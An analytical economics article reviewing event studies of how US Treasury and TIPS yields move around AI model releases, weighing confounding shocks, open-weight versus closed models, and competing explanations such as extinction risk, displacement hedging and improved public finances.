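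### Why don't yields rise on slower news?

If good news about AI progress lowers yields, bad news should raise them. Around releases that suggested slower progress, nominal yields instead fell by small, insignificant amounts, and TIPS yields stayed close to the placebo average.

Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't bad news. The Metaculus question is about when AI will reach a particular threshold, but investors may care about other things, such as how capable AI will eventually become. A release could lead forecasters to push back their date for general robotic abilities and still lead investors to raise their estimate of how much AI will matter.

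They looked for evidence of this in another Metaculus question, on whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040. Around the 13 slower-news releases, the probability rose three times, fell once and otherwise stayed the same, with an average increase of 0.5 percentage points. Around the 17 faster-news releases, it rose seven times and fell once, with an average increase of 1.3 points. By this measure, the slower-news releases were also mildly good news about AI progress, so yields should fall around them too, but by less than around the faster-news releases.

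The evidence for this is thin, and Andrews and Farboodi partly acknowledge that by calling it suggestive. By autumn 2023, forecasters put the probability of human-level AI before 2040 above 95%, so it could not rise much further. The average increases therefore come almost entirely from releases in 2022 and 2023, and only two of the 13 slower-news releases date from those years.

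## Can the yield movements be separated from other shocks?

A 15-day window around a release covers 31 trading days, and a 30-day window covers 61. Most of the news that moves bond prices in that time has nothing to do with AI. Andrews and Farboodi assume this other news averages out over their 30 release dates and run several checks on that assumption.

### Shocks near the release dates

Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023. Investors feared a wider banking crisis, bought Treasuries for safety and began to expect lower interest rates, so yields fell sharply. GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out the following Tuesday, so the regression counts a fall in yields on 10 March as a movement two trading days before a model release.

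The 2025 tariffs cause a similar problem. On 2 April, President Trump announced tariffs on imports from most countries, and bond yields swung widely over the following weeks. The announcement came six trading days after Google released Gemini 2.5 and eight before OpenAI released GPT-4.1, so it falls inside the 15-day windows around both releases. It is also inside the 30-day windows around Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5.

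Changing expectations about the Federal Reserve were less dramatic but may matter as much. Three of the six 2023 release dates were between 3 November and 6 December, when long-term yields were dropping steeply because investors had come to expect rate cuts.

In 2025 the windows overlap so much that one shock can fall within the windows of several releases. The year's sixteen windows of 31 trading days add up to 496 days, about twice the number of trading days in the year.

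A shock that happens to fall near a release makes the estimate less precise, but it doesn't invalidate the permutation test, because random dates can fall near the same shock. A random trading day in 2023 has about a 12% chance of having the bank failure in its 15-day window. Each draw includes six days from 2023, so about 55% of draws have the failure in at least one window. The p-values therefore account for such coincidences, but not for the possibility that laboratories tend to release models when yields are falling.

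Other news also dominates yield movements within each individual window. In the July 2025 version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi compared the size of yield changes regardless of direction. Yields moved about as far around releases as at other times, with p-values above 0.3 at every maturity in the 15-day window. They had expected unusually large movements around releases, in no consistent direction.

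This result doesn't rule out an effect. Suppose other news raises yields by 30 basis points in half the windows and lowers them by 30 in the other half, and each release lowers them by a further 12. The changes are then +18 and –42, and their average size is still 30. But nobody could detect such an effect from a single release.

### Dropping releases and splitting the sample

If one extreme event explained the decline in yields, the decline should disappear when that event is left out. Suppose yields fell by an average of ten basis points around 30 dates, and one of those falls was 70 basis points because of a bank failure. Without that date, the average fall would still be about eight basis points.

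Andrews and Farboodi repeat their analysis leaving out each release date in turn, then every pair and every set of three (680 sets for the 17 faster-news releases alone). Leaving out any one date changes the results little. With two or three left out, yields still decline around faster-news releases, but the decline is no longer statistically significant for some combinations.

The bank failure therefore can't be the whole explanation. The check is less convincing for the tariffs, because leaving out a release doesn't remove the days around it if they also fall in another release's window. Four of the 30-day windows contain the 2 April announcement, so it stays in the data even if any three of those releases are dropped. Similarly, 10 March 2023 remains in the 30-day window of Google's Bard after GPT-4 is dropped.

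Splitting the sample by year deals with this better. There were five faster-news and two slower-news releases from November 2022 to December 2023, three and four in 2024, and nine and seven in 2025. Yields fell around faster-news releases in all three periods. The tariffs of 2025 can't explain the declines of 2023 and 2024, and the bank failure can't explain those of 2024 and 2025, so any alternative explanation has to involve something that recurred across the three periods.

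However, the evidence from each period is weak. The 2024 estimate depends on only three faster-news releases, and even if releases had no effect on yields, three independent estimates would all be negative one time in eight. Around slower-news releases, yields fell in some periods and rose in others.

Other shocks may have affected the slower-news group. The extra yield on corporate bonds over Treasuries rose significantly around those releases, which usually means investors have become more worried about companies defaulting. If that worry had nothing to do with AI, it would have increased demand for Treasuries and lowered their yields, which could have hidden a rise caused by disappointing AI progress.

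### Scheduled events

Laboratories might also time their releases around events that regularly move bond prices. If yields tended to fall around Federal Reserve meetings and laboratories tended to release models near them, yields would fall around releases even if investors ignored AI.

To test this, Andrews and Farboodi draw their random dates from a list of scheduled events instead of from all trading days. If model releases were just a random selection of Federal Reserve meetings, yields should fall about as much around the releases as around other random selections of meetings. They use six lists:

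- Federal Reserve meetings
- consumer price reports
- employment reports
- retail sales reports
- auctions of 10-, 20- and 30-year Treasuries
- annual conferences held by large technology companies

Compared with each of these lists, the decline in long-term yields around faster-news releases remains significant.

This test is weaker for two of the lists, which each contain fewer than 30 dates. There are only 18 conferences, and the Federal Reserve holds eight scheduled meetings a year. Every draw from either list therefore uses the same dates, and only the random division into faster-news and slower-news groups varies.

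AI news also came out around the conferences. Anthropic released Claude 4 on the last day of Microsoft's 2025 developer conference, and OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before Google's 2024 conference. If yields had fallen around conferences too, investors might have been reacting to AI, but in the July 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi found no comparable decline in long-term yields around conferences or Federal Reserve meetings.

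These tests provide little evidence about unscheduled shocks such as a bank failure. They also can't rule out that laboratories time releases directly in response to market conditions, for instance by waiting for a calm week, though laboratories have no obvious reason to choose weeks when long-term yields are about to fall. Andrews and Farboodi argue that the timing of releases depends mostly on when the technical work is finished.

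### Controlling for volatility and news

Another approach is to measure the other news and subtract its usual effect on yields. Andrews and Farboodi add three series to their regression. The Citigroup US Economic Surprise Index summarises how far economic data have differed from forecasts. The other two are the VIX and the San Francisco Fed's news-sentiment index. They include each day's value and the values for the previous 15 trading days, which allows for delayed reactions. For the VIX alone, the equation would be

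change in yield = release effects + a₀ × VIX today + a₁ × VIX yesterday + … + a₁₅ × VIX 15 days ago + unrelated news

Including all three series adds 48 of these extra terms. The release effects now measure only the change in yields that the three series don't predict. Yields still fall around faster-news releases, and the decline remains significant at longer maturities. The changes around slower-news releases are small and mostly insignificant.

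Such controls help only if something other than the release moved them. Suppose yields usually fall by three basis points when the VIX rises by one point. Around a release, the VIX rises by two points and yields fall by ten basis points. The regression attributes six of the ten to the VIX and leaves four for the release. If a bank failure caused the rise in the VIX, four is the correct estimate. But the release may have alarmed shareholders, who then sold shares and bought bonds. The full ten basis points would then be an effect of AI, and the control would have removed more than half of it. The regression can't distinguish the two cases because the data look the same in both.

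A control can also create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose a release reassures shareholders and lowers the VIX by two points but has no effect on bonds. If yields usually rise by six basis points when the VIX falls that much, the regression will attribute a six-basis-point decline to the release, even though yields didn't change. The decline that remains after adding controls is therefore not necessarily a lower bound on the true effect.

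The surprise index is the safest of the three controls, because a model release can't change last month's employment figures. But it covers only economic data, so it would miss a bank failure or a tariff announcement until the effects appeared in that data. The VIX responds quickly to both, but it may also respond to AI, and Björkegren finds weak signs that it does. News sentiment may respond to AI as well, since journalists write about new models. It may even respond to bond yields, in which case controlling for it could remove part of the yield movement the study is meant to explain.

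None of the three controls directly measures how investors expect the Federal Reserve to set interest rates or how much debt they expect the government to issue. A rally like the one in late 2023 could therefore still affect the estimates.

Björkegren uses the same three series, but first predicts yields from the previous 15 days of each, then estimates release effects from the part of yields the prediction doesn't explain. If a release and a control could both account for the same movement, this procedure tends to attribute it to the control. Andrews and Farboodi estimate everything in one regression, which makes it more likely that the movement is attributed to the release. Björkegren notes that AI releases may have contributed to the control series.

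### Open-weight and closed models

All 30 dates in the main sample are release dates of closed models. Björkegren also includes open-weight models, which anyone can download. His sample covers 47 releases, 23 open-weight and 24 closed, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5 in August 2025. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral developed most of the open-weight models, and Google and OpenAI developed the other five.

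The table shows his estimates for the 30-year Treasury yield, in basis points. Each figure is the total change since the window opened 15 trading days before a release, compared with the prevailing trend.

| Trading days from release | Closed | Open-weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| –10 | –4.9 | 4.6 | 9.5 |
| –5 | –9.0 | 7.5 | 16.6 |
| 0 | –13.4 | 5.7 | 19.0 |
| 5 | –16.9 | 10.9 | 27.8 |
| 10 | –16.4 | 11.0 | 27.4 |
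| 15 | –17.6 | 12.8 | 30.4 |

Ten to fifteen days after a release, yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower for closed models and 11 to 15 higher for open-weight models. The difference has a p-value below 0.01. The evidence that yields rise around open-weight releases is weaker, with p-values mostly between 0.04 and 0.08.

The two effects nearly cancel. If we weight the figures for day 15 by the number of releases of each kind, the average is about –3 basis points, and Björkegren's pooled estimate isn't significantly different from zero. An investor who watched yields around every important release might have noticed nothing unusual.

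Intermediate maturities show a similar contrast. The 10-year yield was 19.5 basis points lower 15 days after a closed release and 12.8 basis points higher after an open-weight one. The 1-year yield differed little between the two kinds of release. For 30-year TIPS yields, the gap was only 15 to 18 basis points, because expected inflation also fell around closed releases and rose around open-weight ones.

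The gap between open and closed releases remains when he leaves out a release of each kind, though in some cases it is no longer statistically significant. Shuffling the "open" and "closed" labels among the releases rarely produced such a gap. In his simulations, 95% confidence intervals contain the true value only about 91% or 92% of the time, so his standard errors are slightly too small. This matters little for the gap, which has a p-value below 0.01, but it weakens the already borderline result for open-weight releases.

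The overlap between the two groups is a more serious problem. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024 and Meta released Llama 3.3 the next day. Their windows share 30 of 31 trading days, so yields changed by almost the same amount over both. The regression can separate the effects only by using other releases and assuming that the effects are additive. With this much overlap, an error that makes one estimate too low tends to make the other too high, which could exaggerate the difference between the groups.

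A simpler calculation suggests that overlap isn't the whole explanation. Björkegren also took the median change over each group's windows, without correcting for overlap, and found about –10 basis points for closed models and +10 for open-weight ones.

Even so, the falls and rises aren't independent evidence. Long-term Treasury yields were higher at the end of his sample period than at the start. If they fell during the windows around closed releases, they must have risen on other days, and many open-weight releases came out on or near those days. Yields would then probably have risen somewhat around open-weight releases even if investors had ignored them.

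If the contrast is real, progress in AI can't by itself explain why yields fall, because open-weight and closed models use similar technology. Björkegren checked whether other differences might explain the contrast, comparing releases by how highly users rated the model, how close it was to the best available, and how forecasts of general AI moved. Among open-weight models, he also compared Chinese developers with others. None of these made a consistent difference. Open-weight models tend to lag behind the best closed ones, so their releases may contain less news, but that would make yields move less, not in the opposite direction.

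He suggests that investors may expect open and closed AI to have different economic effects. Alternatively, open-weight and closed releases may have happened to coincide with different kinds of unrelated news.

Andrews and Farboodi partly tested whether this matters by adding 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models had open weights. Yields still fell around faster-news releases in this larger sample, but the result was less significant. We'd expect that if open-weight releases push yields up, but also if they only add noise. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the larger sample by forecast, not by openness, so it doesn't directly test the contrast between open and closed releases.

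### Do forecasts of AI progress explain the pattern?

Most financial shocks wouldn't produce the difference in yield movements between faster-news and slower-news releases. A bank failure lowers bond yields, but it gives forecasters no reason to expect general AI sooner. They might expect it later if the failure made funding for AI companies scarcer. So if yields fall mainly when the forecast date moves earlier, AI is a more plausible cause than general financial trouble.

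Björkegren probably found no clear difference between the two groups in large part because his sample combines closed and open-weight models. If faster progress lowers yields around closed releases but raises them around open-weight ones, the two effects cancel. His separate estimates fit this explanation. When the forecast date moved earlier, yields fell more around closed releases and rose very slightly more around open-weight ones, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it.

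The studies also differ in their statistical tests. Björkegren tests whether the two groups differ from each other, while Andrews and Farboodi compare each group with random dates. Their rank correlation is closer to his test, but it is strong only in the 15-day window.

The lists of closed models differ too. Björkegren's sample stops in August 2025, while Andrews and Farboodi include five later dates. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss. Andrews and Farboodi count that date as a closed release, while Björkegren counts it as an open-weight one.

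The closest comparison would apply both methods to the same list of closed models. Until someone does this, the pattern in forecasts is helpful evidence that AI was responsible, but no independent test has confirmed it.

### Changes between versions of the study

Andrews and Farboodi have revised their study considerably since first publishing it in July 2025. The table compares three versions. The last row shows the fall in the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance that the average release would imply under a simple model, if nothing else had moved yields.

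| | July 2025 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI, xAI | The same five | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
| Release dates | 15, in 2023–24 | 15, in 2023–24 | 30, from November 2022 to December 2025 |
| Main estimate | Mean change | Median and mean change | Regression |
| Main window | 15 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| Metaculus forecasts | Not used | Supporting evidence | Used to sort releases |
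| Implied fall in yearly chance | 0.132 points | 0.208 points | 0.098 points |

Long-term yields fell in every version, which is reassuring. But the estimate of how far investors changed their minds more than halved between September 2025 and July 2026. The figures aren't strictly comparable. For example, the July 2025 estimate came from nominal Treasury yields up to 10 years ahead, whereas the 2026 estimate came from TIPS yields 10 to 20 years ahead.

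Some secondary results also weakened. In July 2025, Andrews and Farboodi found a marginally significant fall in the dollar around releases. In the larger sample, the dollar's movements were small and mostly insignificant.

The original sample stopped at the end of 2024, partly to exclude the tariff announcements. Adding 2025 provided a partly independent test of the original finding, but it also brought in a year with large policy shocks. Yields again fell around faster-news releases. This gives the result some support, although Andrews and Farboodi began sorting releases by forecast only after studying the earlier data.

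In July 2025, Andrews and Farboodi chose the laboratories that were in Arena's top ten on 29 June 2025, a date after the period they were studying. This included DeepSeek, which few people would have called a leading laboratory in 2023. In 2026, they instead used rankings from more than two years and dropped DeepSeek, which had a model in the top ten in only 24% of the rankings in which it appeared, compared with at least 62% for each of the four laboratories they kept. The new rule is better at identifying the most advanced models, but it also left only closed models in the sample.

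Some dates also differ from those in the first version. The date for xAI's Grok 1.5 moved from March to May 2024, and the date for OpenAI's o1 moved from its full release in December to its preview in September. The date for Google's Gemini 2.0 moved from December 2024 to the release of its Flash version in January 2025. Only 11 of the 15 dates used in the first version remain. The o1 preview is a reasonable choice, since the public could use it. But this choice may affect the results, because leaving out o1 had made the declines in the first version somewhat larger.

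A shorter window contains less unrelated news, but it also gave weaker results. In July 2025, a window of five trading days on either side of release gave p-values of 0.11 to 0.12 for Treasuries of ten years or more, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for the 15-day window. Yields had begun to fall about seven trading days before release, so the five-day window missed part of the decline. Björkegren also found a smaller contrast between open-weight and closed models in the five-day window.

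The choice of forecast question determines which releases count as good news. If Andrews and Farboodi had sorted releases by the probability of human-level AI before 2040, ten would have been good news, two bad news and 18 neither, leaving too few bad-news releases to study. Another Metaculus question, on when world output will first grow by more than 30% in a year, is much closer to what the theory of interest rates requires. But only 144 people had answered it by June 2026, far fewer than had answered the question Andrews and Farboodi used.

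Releases after 8 July 2026 could provide a better test. Andrews and Farboodi published their current choice of laboratories, windows and forecast question that day. If they keep the same choices for later releases, they can't have made them to fit how yields moved around those releases.

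## Why might good news about AI lower yields?

If AI releases did cause yields to fall, either investors must have concluded from the releases that growth or extinction was less likely, or bond prices depend on something the simple theory leaves out. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several possible explanations and say they can't distinguish between them with their data. But most of these explanations also imply movements in other prices, such as those of shares, corporate bonds and insurance against a US default, and some fit those prices better than others.

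### What a single investor would have to believe

Andrews and Farboodi first convert the falls in yields into changes in belief, using the model behind the interest-rate formula, in which a single investor consumes everything the economy produces. They use forward yields, the returns that bond prices imply for lending between two future dates. For example, the prices of a 10-year and a 20-year bond determine the forward yield for years 10 to 20. They use only periods that start ten years ahead, which leaves out whatever happens before AI affects long-run growth.

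They take the average change in TIPS forward yields from 30 trading days before a release to 30 days after it, and subtract the average change over all windows of that length. They do this for lending periods of one to ten years and fit a straight line to the results. The line starts 0.098 percentage points below zero, lower than in about 99% of random draws. Its slope is almost zero and could easily be due to chance.

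Greater uncertainty about long-run growth lowers yields more at longer horizons, so it would have made the line slope downwards. The line was flat, so Andrews and Farboodi conclude that uncertainty played very little role. But the flat slope doesn't rule out that investors came to see a constant yearly chance of a slump, because that would lower forward yields equally at every horizon.

The average fall of 0.098 points could mean that investors lowered their growth forecasts. With a risk aversion of 2, the average release would have taken 0.049 points off expected annual consumption growth, and all 30 releases together would have taken off 1.47 points, most of a normal growth rate of about 2%. If yields respond to growth as weakly as Chow and colleagues estimated, by an average of 0.53 points for each point of growth, the 30 releases would have taken off 5.5 points, which is not believable.

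The other reading is that each release lowered the yearly probability investors assigned to extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 percentage points, for a total of 2.93 points. Since a probability can't fall below zero, they must have started in late 2022 with at least 2.93% a year, unless other news raised it between releases. If the probability were 2.93% every year, the chance of such an outcome would be 59% over 30 years and 26% over the ten years that the estimate covers.

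The 30-year TIPS yield in January 2023 seems too low to have included 2.93 percentage points of compensation for possible extinction or abundance. Without that compensation, it would have been about –1.5%, a full point below its lowest monthly average on record.

However, multiplying by 30 exaggerates both totals, because the simple averages count many days more than once. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, more than twice the number of trading days in the period. Even half of the 2.93 points would still require a starting probability of about 36% over 30 years.

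Both readings also imply an odd reaction to the news. Yields fell most when forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier, but faster progress should bring both extinction and abundance closer. There is no evidence that these releases reassured investors about safety, though a release could do so. The growth reading requires investors to think that better AI will slow growth across the whole economy.

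### How much could the odds of extinction explain?

In their test with Treasury and TIPS prices, Andrews and Farboodi call the change in the price ratio "marginally significant" at longer maturities, but then say they "strongly reject" the idea that the odds of extinction or abundance were the sole cause. The stronger wording may suit the longest bonds, but "marginally significant" is the safer description of the result as a whole.

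Even a decisive rejection in the ratio test wouldn't rule out a large effect from a lower chance of extinction, because a lower chance reduces nominal and real yields equally. On Björkegren's estimates for closed models, it could explain the whole fall of 7 to 10 basis points in the 30-year TIPS yield and the same number of basis points of the larger fall in the Treasury yield. Something else, probably lower expected inflation, would have to explain the rest. The stronger objection is that this explanation would require a large change in beliefs about extinction.

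### Expected rates or the term premium?

A long yield can fall because investors expect lower short-term rates or because they require a smaller term premium. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) use four models of Treasury and TIPS prices to infer r\*, which they measure as the average real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. Their estimates exclude the term premium, and some also exclude the liquidity premium on TIPS.

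Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four estimates of r* over three-day windows around AI releases. Each estimate fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points, so a smaller term premium can't fully explain the fall in yields. Many estimates of r* have nevertheless risen by about one percentage point since 2020.

These totals imply much more ordinary beliefs. In the single-investor model, a fall of 0.35 points would require a starting probability of extinction or abundance of at least 0.35% a year, or 10% over 30 years. It could also come from a drop in expected growth of less than 0.2 points. But Andrews and Farboodi found that yields start to fall two to three weeks before a release, so three-day windows probably miss much of the movement.

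The asset manager PIMCO reports a bigger fall, using the real rate that bond prices imply for a five-year period starting in five years. This rate fell by a total of about one percentage point on 43 days with important model releases since January 2023, although it rose by about one point over the whole period. PIMCO estimates that a smaller term premium explains around half of the decline in long-term yields around releases. In its article, PIMCO doesn't compare the 43 days with randomly chosen days, so the total may be partly due to chance.

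AI could still have contributed to the overall rise in rates, even if releases push yields down. Companies announce their data-centre budgets and bond sales at other times, so AI borrowing could push yields up between releases.

### Other prices around the releases

Andrews and Farboodi ran the same regression on several other series, using a window of 30 trading days on either side of a release. These series included credit default swaps on US government debt, which pay out if the government defaults.

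| Price | Faster-news releases | Slower-news releases |
|---|---|---|
| Breakeven inflation | Insignificant rise at short maturities; fall at long ones, marginally significant at the longest | Fall at all maturities, largest at short ones and often marginally significant |
| Corporate spreads (extra yield over Treasuries) | Small, insignificant fall | Significant rise |
| Five-year US default swaps | Mostly at the placebo average, with a significant movement early in the window | Mostly at the placebo average |
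| S&P 500 and Nvidia shares | Mostly at the placebo average | Mostly at the placebo average |

These results count against the idea that faster AI progress made investors more pessimistic about growth. If it had, we would expect news of faster progress to lower share prices and widen corporate spreads, since companies default more often in a weak economy. Instead, spreads widened and expected inflation fell around the releases that suggested slower progress. This looks more like investors worrying that disappointing AI would weaken the economy, though unrelated shocks could also have caused it.

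The share prices are weaker evidence than they seem, because higher expected profits and higher discount rates can have offsetting effects on them. Nvidia's shares are also so volatile that an average over 30 releases could easily hide a change of a few percent.

Corporate spreads have become harder to interpret as AI companies have borrowed more. US companies with good credit ratings issued about $1.7 trillion of bonds in the first seven months of 2026, 27% more than a year earlier. Ed Yardeni observed that spreads on AI-related bonds had barely widened and that Treasury yields had risen instead (Fortune, 2026). MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) takes a different view, noting that spreads on many of the largest AI borrowers' bonds had been creeping up since autumn 2025, when those companies began to issue more debt. Only the last five release dates in Andrews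 and Farboodi's sample fall in that period, so the extra borrowing probably had little effect on their averages. It will matter more if the study is repeated with releases from 2026.

### What if bondholders miss the boom?

The single-investor model can't represent a boom that makes some people richer and others poorer. Suppose workers consume 60 of every 100 units today and shareholders consume the other 40. Ten years later, AI has raised the total to 150, but workers consume only 50. With a risk aversion of 2, an extra unit is then worth 1.44 times as much to a worker as it is today. Workers would therefore accept an annual yield 3.6 points lower than if they expected their consumption to stay the same. A calculation based only on total consumption would give a yield 8.1 points higher.

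In Maresca's 2026 model, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. If the people who determine the price of safe bonds own few such assets, or their work becomes less valuable, their consumption may fall while the economy grows. They then want to save more, which lowers safe yields.

In Maresca's main calibration, the safe rate falls to near zero despite much faster growth, and the equity premium (the extra return on shares over safe assets) rises from 6% to more than 20%, according to the abstract that Marginal Revolution reproduced. Bond yields fall only slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly. Small falls in yields could therefore accompany a very large change in what investors expect from AI.

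In Maresca's 2025 model, by contrast, competition for wealth pushes one-year interest rates up to 10–16% before transformative AI arrives. Rates reach about 35% once it has arrived and the economy is growing by 30% a year. Whether AI raises or lowers rates evidently depends on assumptions about who gains from it and how they can secure a share.

In the example of workers and shareholders, the shareholders expect their consumption to rise from 40 to 100, so they would gladly borrow from workers at much higher rates than workers require. If they could borrow freely, they would bid up the interest rate. Yields can fall only if something limits their borrowing, such as lenders' restrictions or the danger of owing money after a crash in share prices. These limits also weaken Chow and colleagues' argument that the richest investors should have the most influence on interest rates, because those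 investors can't necessarily borrow against gains that haven't arrived.

Maresca's 2026 results imply that investors should demand more compensation for risk after good AI news. Wachter and Wachter also predict a higher equity premium, although they expect the safe rate to rise. If investors demanded more compensation, we might expect corporate spreads to widen around faster-news releases, but they narrowed slightly. That is mild evidence against this explanation, but faster growth would also make companies less likely to default, which could offset any widening.

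### Bonds as insurance against AI

In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), investors fear a sudden event in which AI transforms the economy and displaces them. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification and a set of tests, and AI agents produced most of the paper. Chen says that the agents made minor mathematical errors and that one result about AI development is wrong as written. Neither problem affects the mechanism described here.

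In what Chen calls a singularity, total consumption rises by 50% but a typical household's share of it halves, so the household has 25% less to spend. With a risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before (0.75^(–4)). At the same time, AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only a fifth.

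Households want to insure themselves by buying stakes in the AI companies that gain most, but founders and early investors hold many of those stakes and don't sell them to the public. Households buy publicly traded AI shares instead. If they put the chance of a singularity at 1% a year, the price of these shares relative to their dividends rises to roughly twice that of other shares.

Households in Chen's model can trade only shares, but Andrews and Farboodi note that the same fear of displacement could raise the price of bonds. With Chen's numbers and no risk of extinction, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity would lower the yield on a safe bond by about 2.1 percentage points. A rise of only about 0.05 percentage points in that yearly chance would therefore explain a fall of 0.098 points in the yield. Unlike the single-investor readings, this one implies that good news about AI should lower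 yields, because faster AI progress makes displacement more likely.

Extinction risk counteracts this effect, but with the same numbers, a greater chance of a singularity still lowers bond yields as long as fewer than about 68% of singularities end in extinction. Investors could therefore be quite worried about extinction and still bid up bonds when AI improves.

This mechanism fits the shape of the yield curve fairly well. A constant yearly risk of displacement would lower forward yields equally at every horizon, and Andrews and Farboodi found that pattern for all releases together. If a release made displacement seem closer, yields should fall most at short maturities, as TIPS yields did around faster-news releases.

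AI shares should also gain relative to other shares, but Nvidia's did not consistently. The gain might be too small to notice. If valuations rise steadily with the probability, the increase of 0.05 points would make AI shares only about 3% more expensive relative to others, and Nvidia's share price often moves that much in a day.

PIMCO prefers a simpler version of this explanation, in which workers save more because they fear losing their jobs. It contrasts AI with the computers and software of the late 1990s, which made workers more productive and raised incomes widely. Testing this explanation directly would require data on household saving, because bond prices don't show whether households more exposed to AI save more after releases.

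### More saving by the rich

Yields could also fall because the people who gain most from AI save much of what they gain. Suppose wealthy investors save 50 cents of each extra dollar and workers save 10 cents. If AI shifts $100 of income from workers to investors, total saving rises by $40. Unless companies want to borrow that much more, interest rates have to fall until they do. This could happen without anyone expecting a slump, even if everyone's consumption is rising.

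*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) builds a model of this kind. Normally, each additional machine adds less to output, because there are too few workers to use it. AI capital does the work of labour, so its returns decline more slowly as companies build more of it. Most of the gains go to owners of capital, who save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. Their saving lowers interest rates, which supports high share prices and encourages further investment.

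Caballero has since changed his account of how the economy gets there. In his July 2026 version, the economy can settle with either a little AI capital or a lot, and only a period of unusual optimism moves it from the first state to the second. In the revised abstract, the real interest rate rises during this period because investment has to increase and capital owners must postpone consumption to pay for it. The rate ends up lower only after the economy has accumulated enough capital. If optimism fades too soon, the economy returns to the state with little AI capital.

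The revised model predicts that releases that increase optimism will raise real rates at first and lower them later. TIPS yields did the reverse around faster-news releases, falling most at short maturities. The January version fits the bond data better because, as Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, investors' gains lead directly to more saving and lower rates.

Both versions are hard to reconcile with share prices. If good AI news makes capital owners richer, it should raise the S&P 500, or at least Nvidia's share price. The gains could have gone to the owners of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded during the period. But it would be strange for those investors to gain enough to affect global saving while Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, had no noticeable gain.

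### Safer government debt

The explanations so far treat government bonds as safe. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron instead argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that Treasuries are a bet on economic growth, because faster growth makes it easier for the government to service its debt.

The government ultimately repays its debts out of primary surpluses, which are tax revenues minus all spending except interest. Faster growth raises tax revenue slightly more than proportionally, because rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets. It affects spending much less, because ageing drives most of the increase in health spending, Congress sets many other budgets each year, and existing pensioners' benefits follow prices rather than wages. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade,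 revenue would be $572 billion lower but mandatory spending only $43 billion lower.

Kung, Lustig and Paron use these estimates to value US debt. The deficits that the government expects over the next 30 years have a present value of $12.5 trillion. The debt's market value is $32.1 trillion, so investors must be counting on later surpluses worth $44.6 trillion. An extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth reduces the present value of the deficits to $11.2 trillion and leaves the value of later surpluses almost unchanged, so the debt's value rises by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%.

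This estimate already allows for growth raising real interest rates, as in the standard theory. Without that allowance, the gain would be $2.5 trillion. In this calculation, the effect of growth on public finances therefore outweighs the effect that Chow and colleagues rely on.

The corresponding fall in nominal yields is less certain. Kung, Lustig and Paron give it as about 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another, perhaps because they assume a different sensitivity of bond prices to yields each time. They also give two values, 1.07% and 1.53%, for how much revenue rises when GDP rises by 1%.

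But with either yield figure, the required change in growth expectations is small. Around the 17 earlier releases considered, the 10-year Treasury yield fell by nine basis points over 15 days. That would correspond to an increase in expected annual growth of about 0.01 points per release, or 0.3 to 0.4 points over 30 releases. It is much more plausible that three years of AI progress raised growth forecasts by this much than that it lowered them by 1.47 points.

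Because a bond's payments are fixed, better public finances can raise its price only if investors were worried about those finances. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors have become less willing to pay extra for the safety of Treasuries. The Two Cents attributes 39 of the 101 basis points to lower expected inflation, 44 to a smaller term premium and 17 to a higher convenience yield, which is the return investors give up because Treasuries are safe and easy to sell.

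Andrews and Farboodi checked whether Treasuries had become safer. If they had, default swaps on US debt should have become cheaper, but swap prices mostly stayed at the placebo average, even though the swaps covered the same five-year horizon at which yields fell. This is good evidence that investors didn't become less afraid of an outright default, but weaker evidence against the fiscal explanation, because a government that borrows in its own currency can let inflation reduce its debts instead of defaulting. Less fear of inflation would lower Treasury yields but need not affect default swaps.

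The gap between corporate and Treasury yields narrowed slightly around releases that suggested faster AI progress. It should have widened if Treasuries became safer and corporate bonds did not. But a widening would be hard to detect, because only one of the three parts of the effect, the convenience yield, is specific to Treasuries, and it accounts for about a sixth of the total. When Treasury yields fall by ten basis points, the gap should widen by less than two.

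Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates are a more serious problem for Kung, Lustig and Paron's mechanism, which assumes that real rates rise with productivity. They measure real rates and exclude the term premium, so neither lower expected inflation nor a smaller term premium should affect them, yet the estimates fell. The mechanism might explain the roughly half of the decline that PIMCO attributes to the term premium, but the rest needs another explanation.

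Their calculation also depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue. They acknowledge that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. PIMCO adds that the government might have to spend more on transfers, for instance to workers who lose jobs to AI. Revenue would also rise less if AI shifted income from wages to profits, which the US generally taxes less. The more AI benefits the wealthy, as in the models by Maresca and Caballero, the less it is likely to help public finances.

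### Lower policy rates and delayed investment

Investors might also expect the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates lower because of AI. The argument is that AI lets the economy produce more, so the Fed can set lower rates without causing inflation. Christensen and Rudebusch attribute this view to Stephen Miran, a former Fed governor, and Kevin Warsh. Governor Michael Barr has argued the opposite, and in 2025 he slightly raised his estimate of the neutral rate because of higher productivity.

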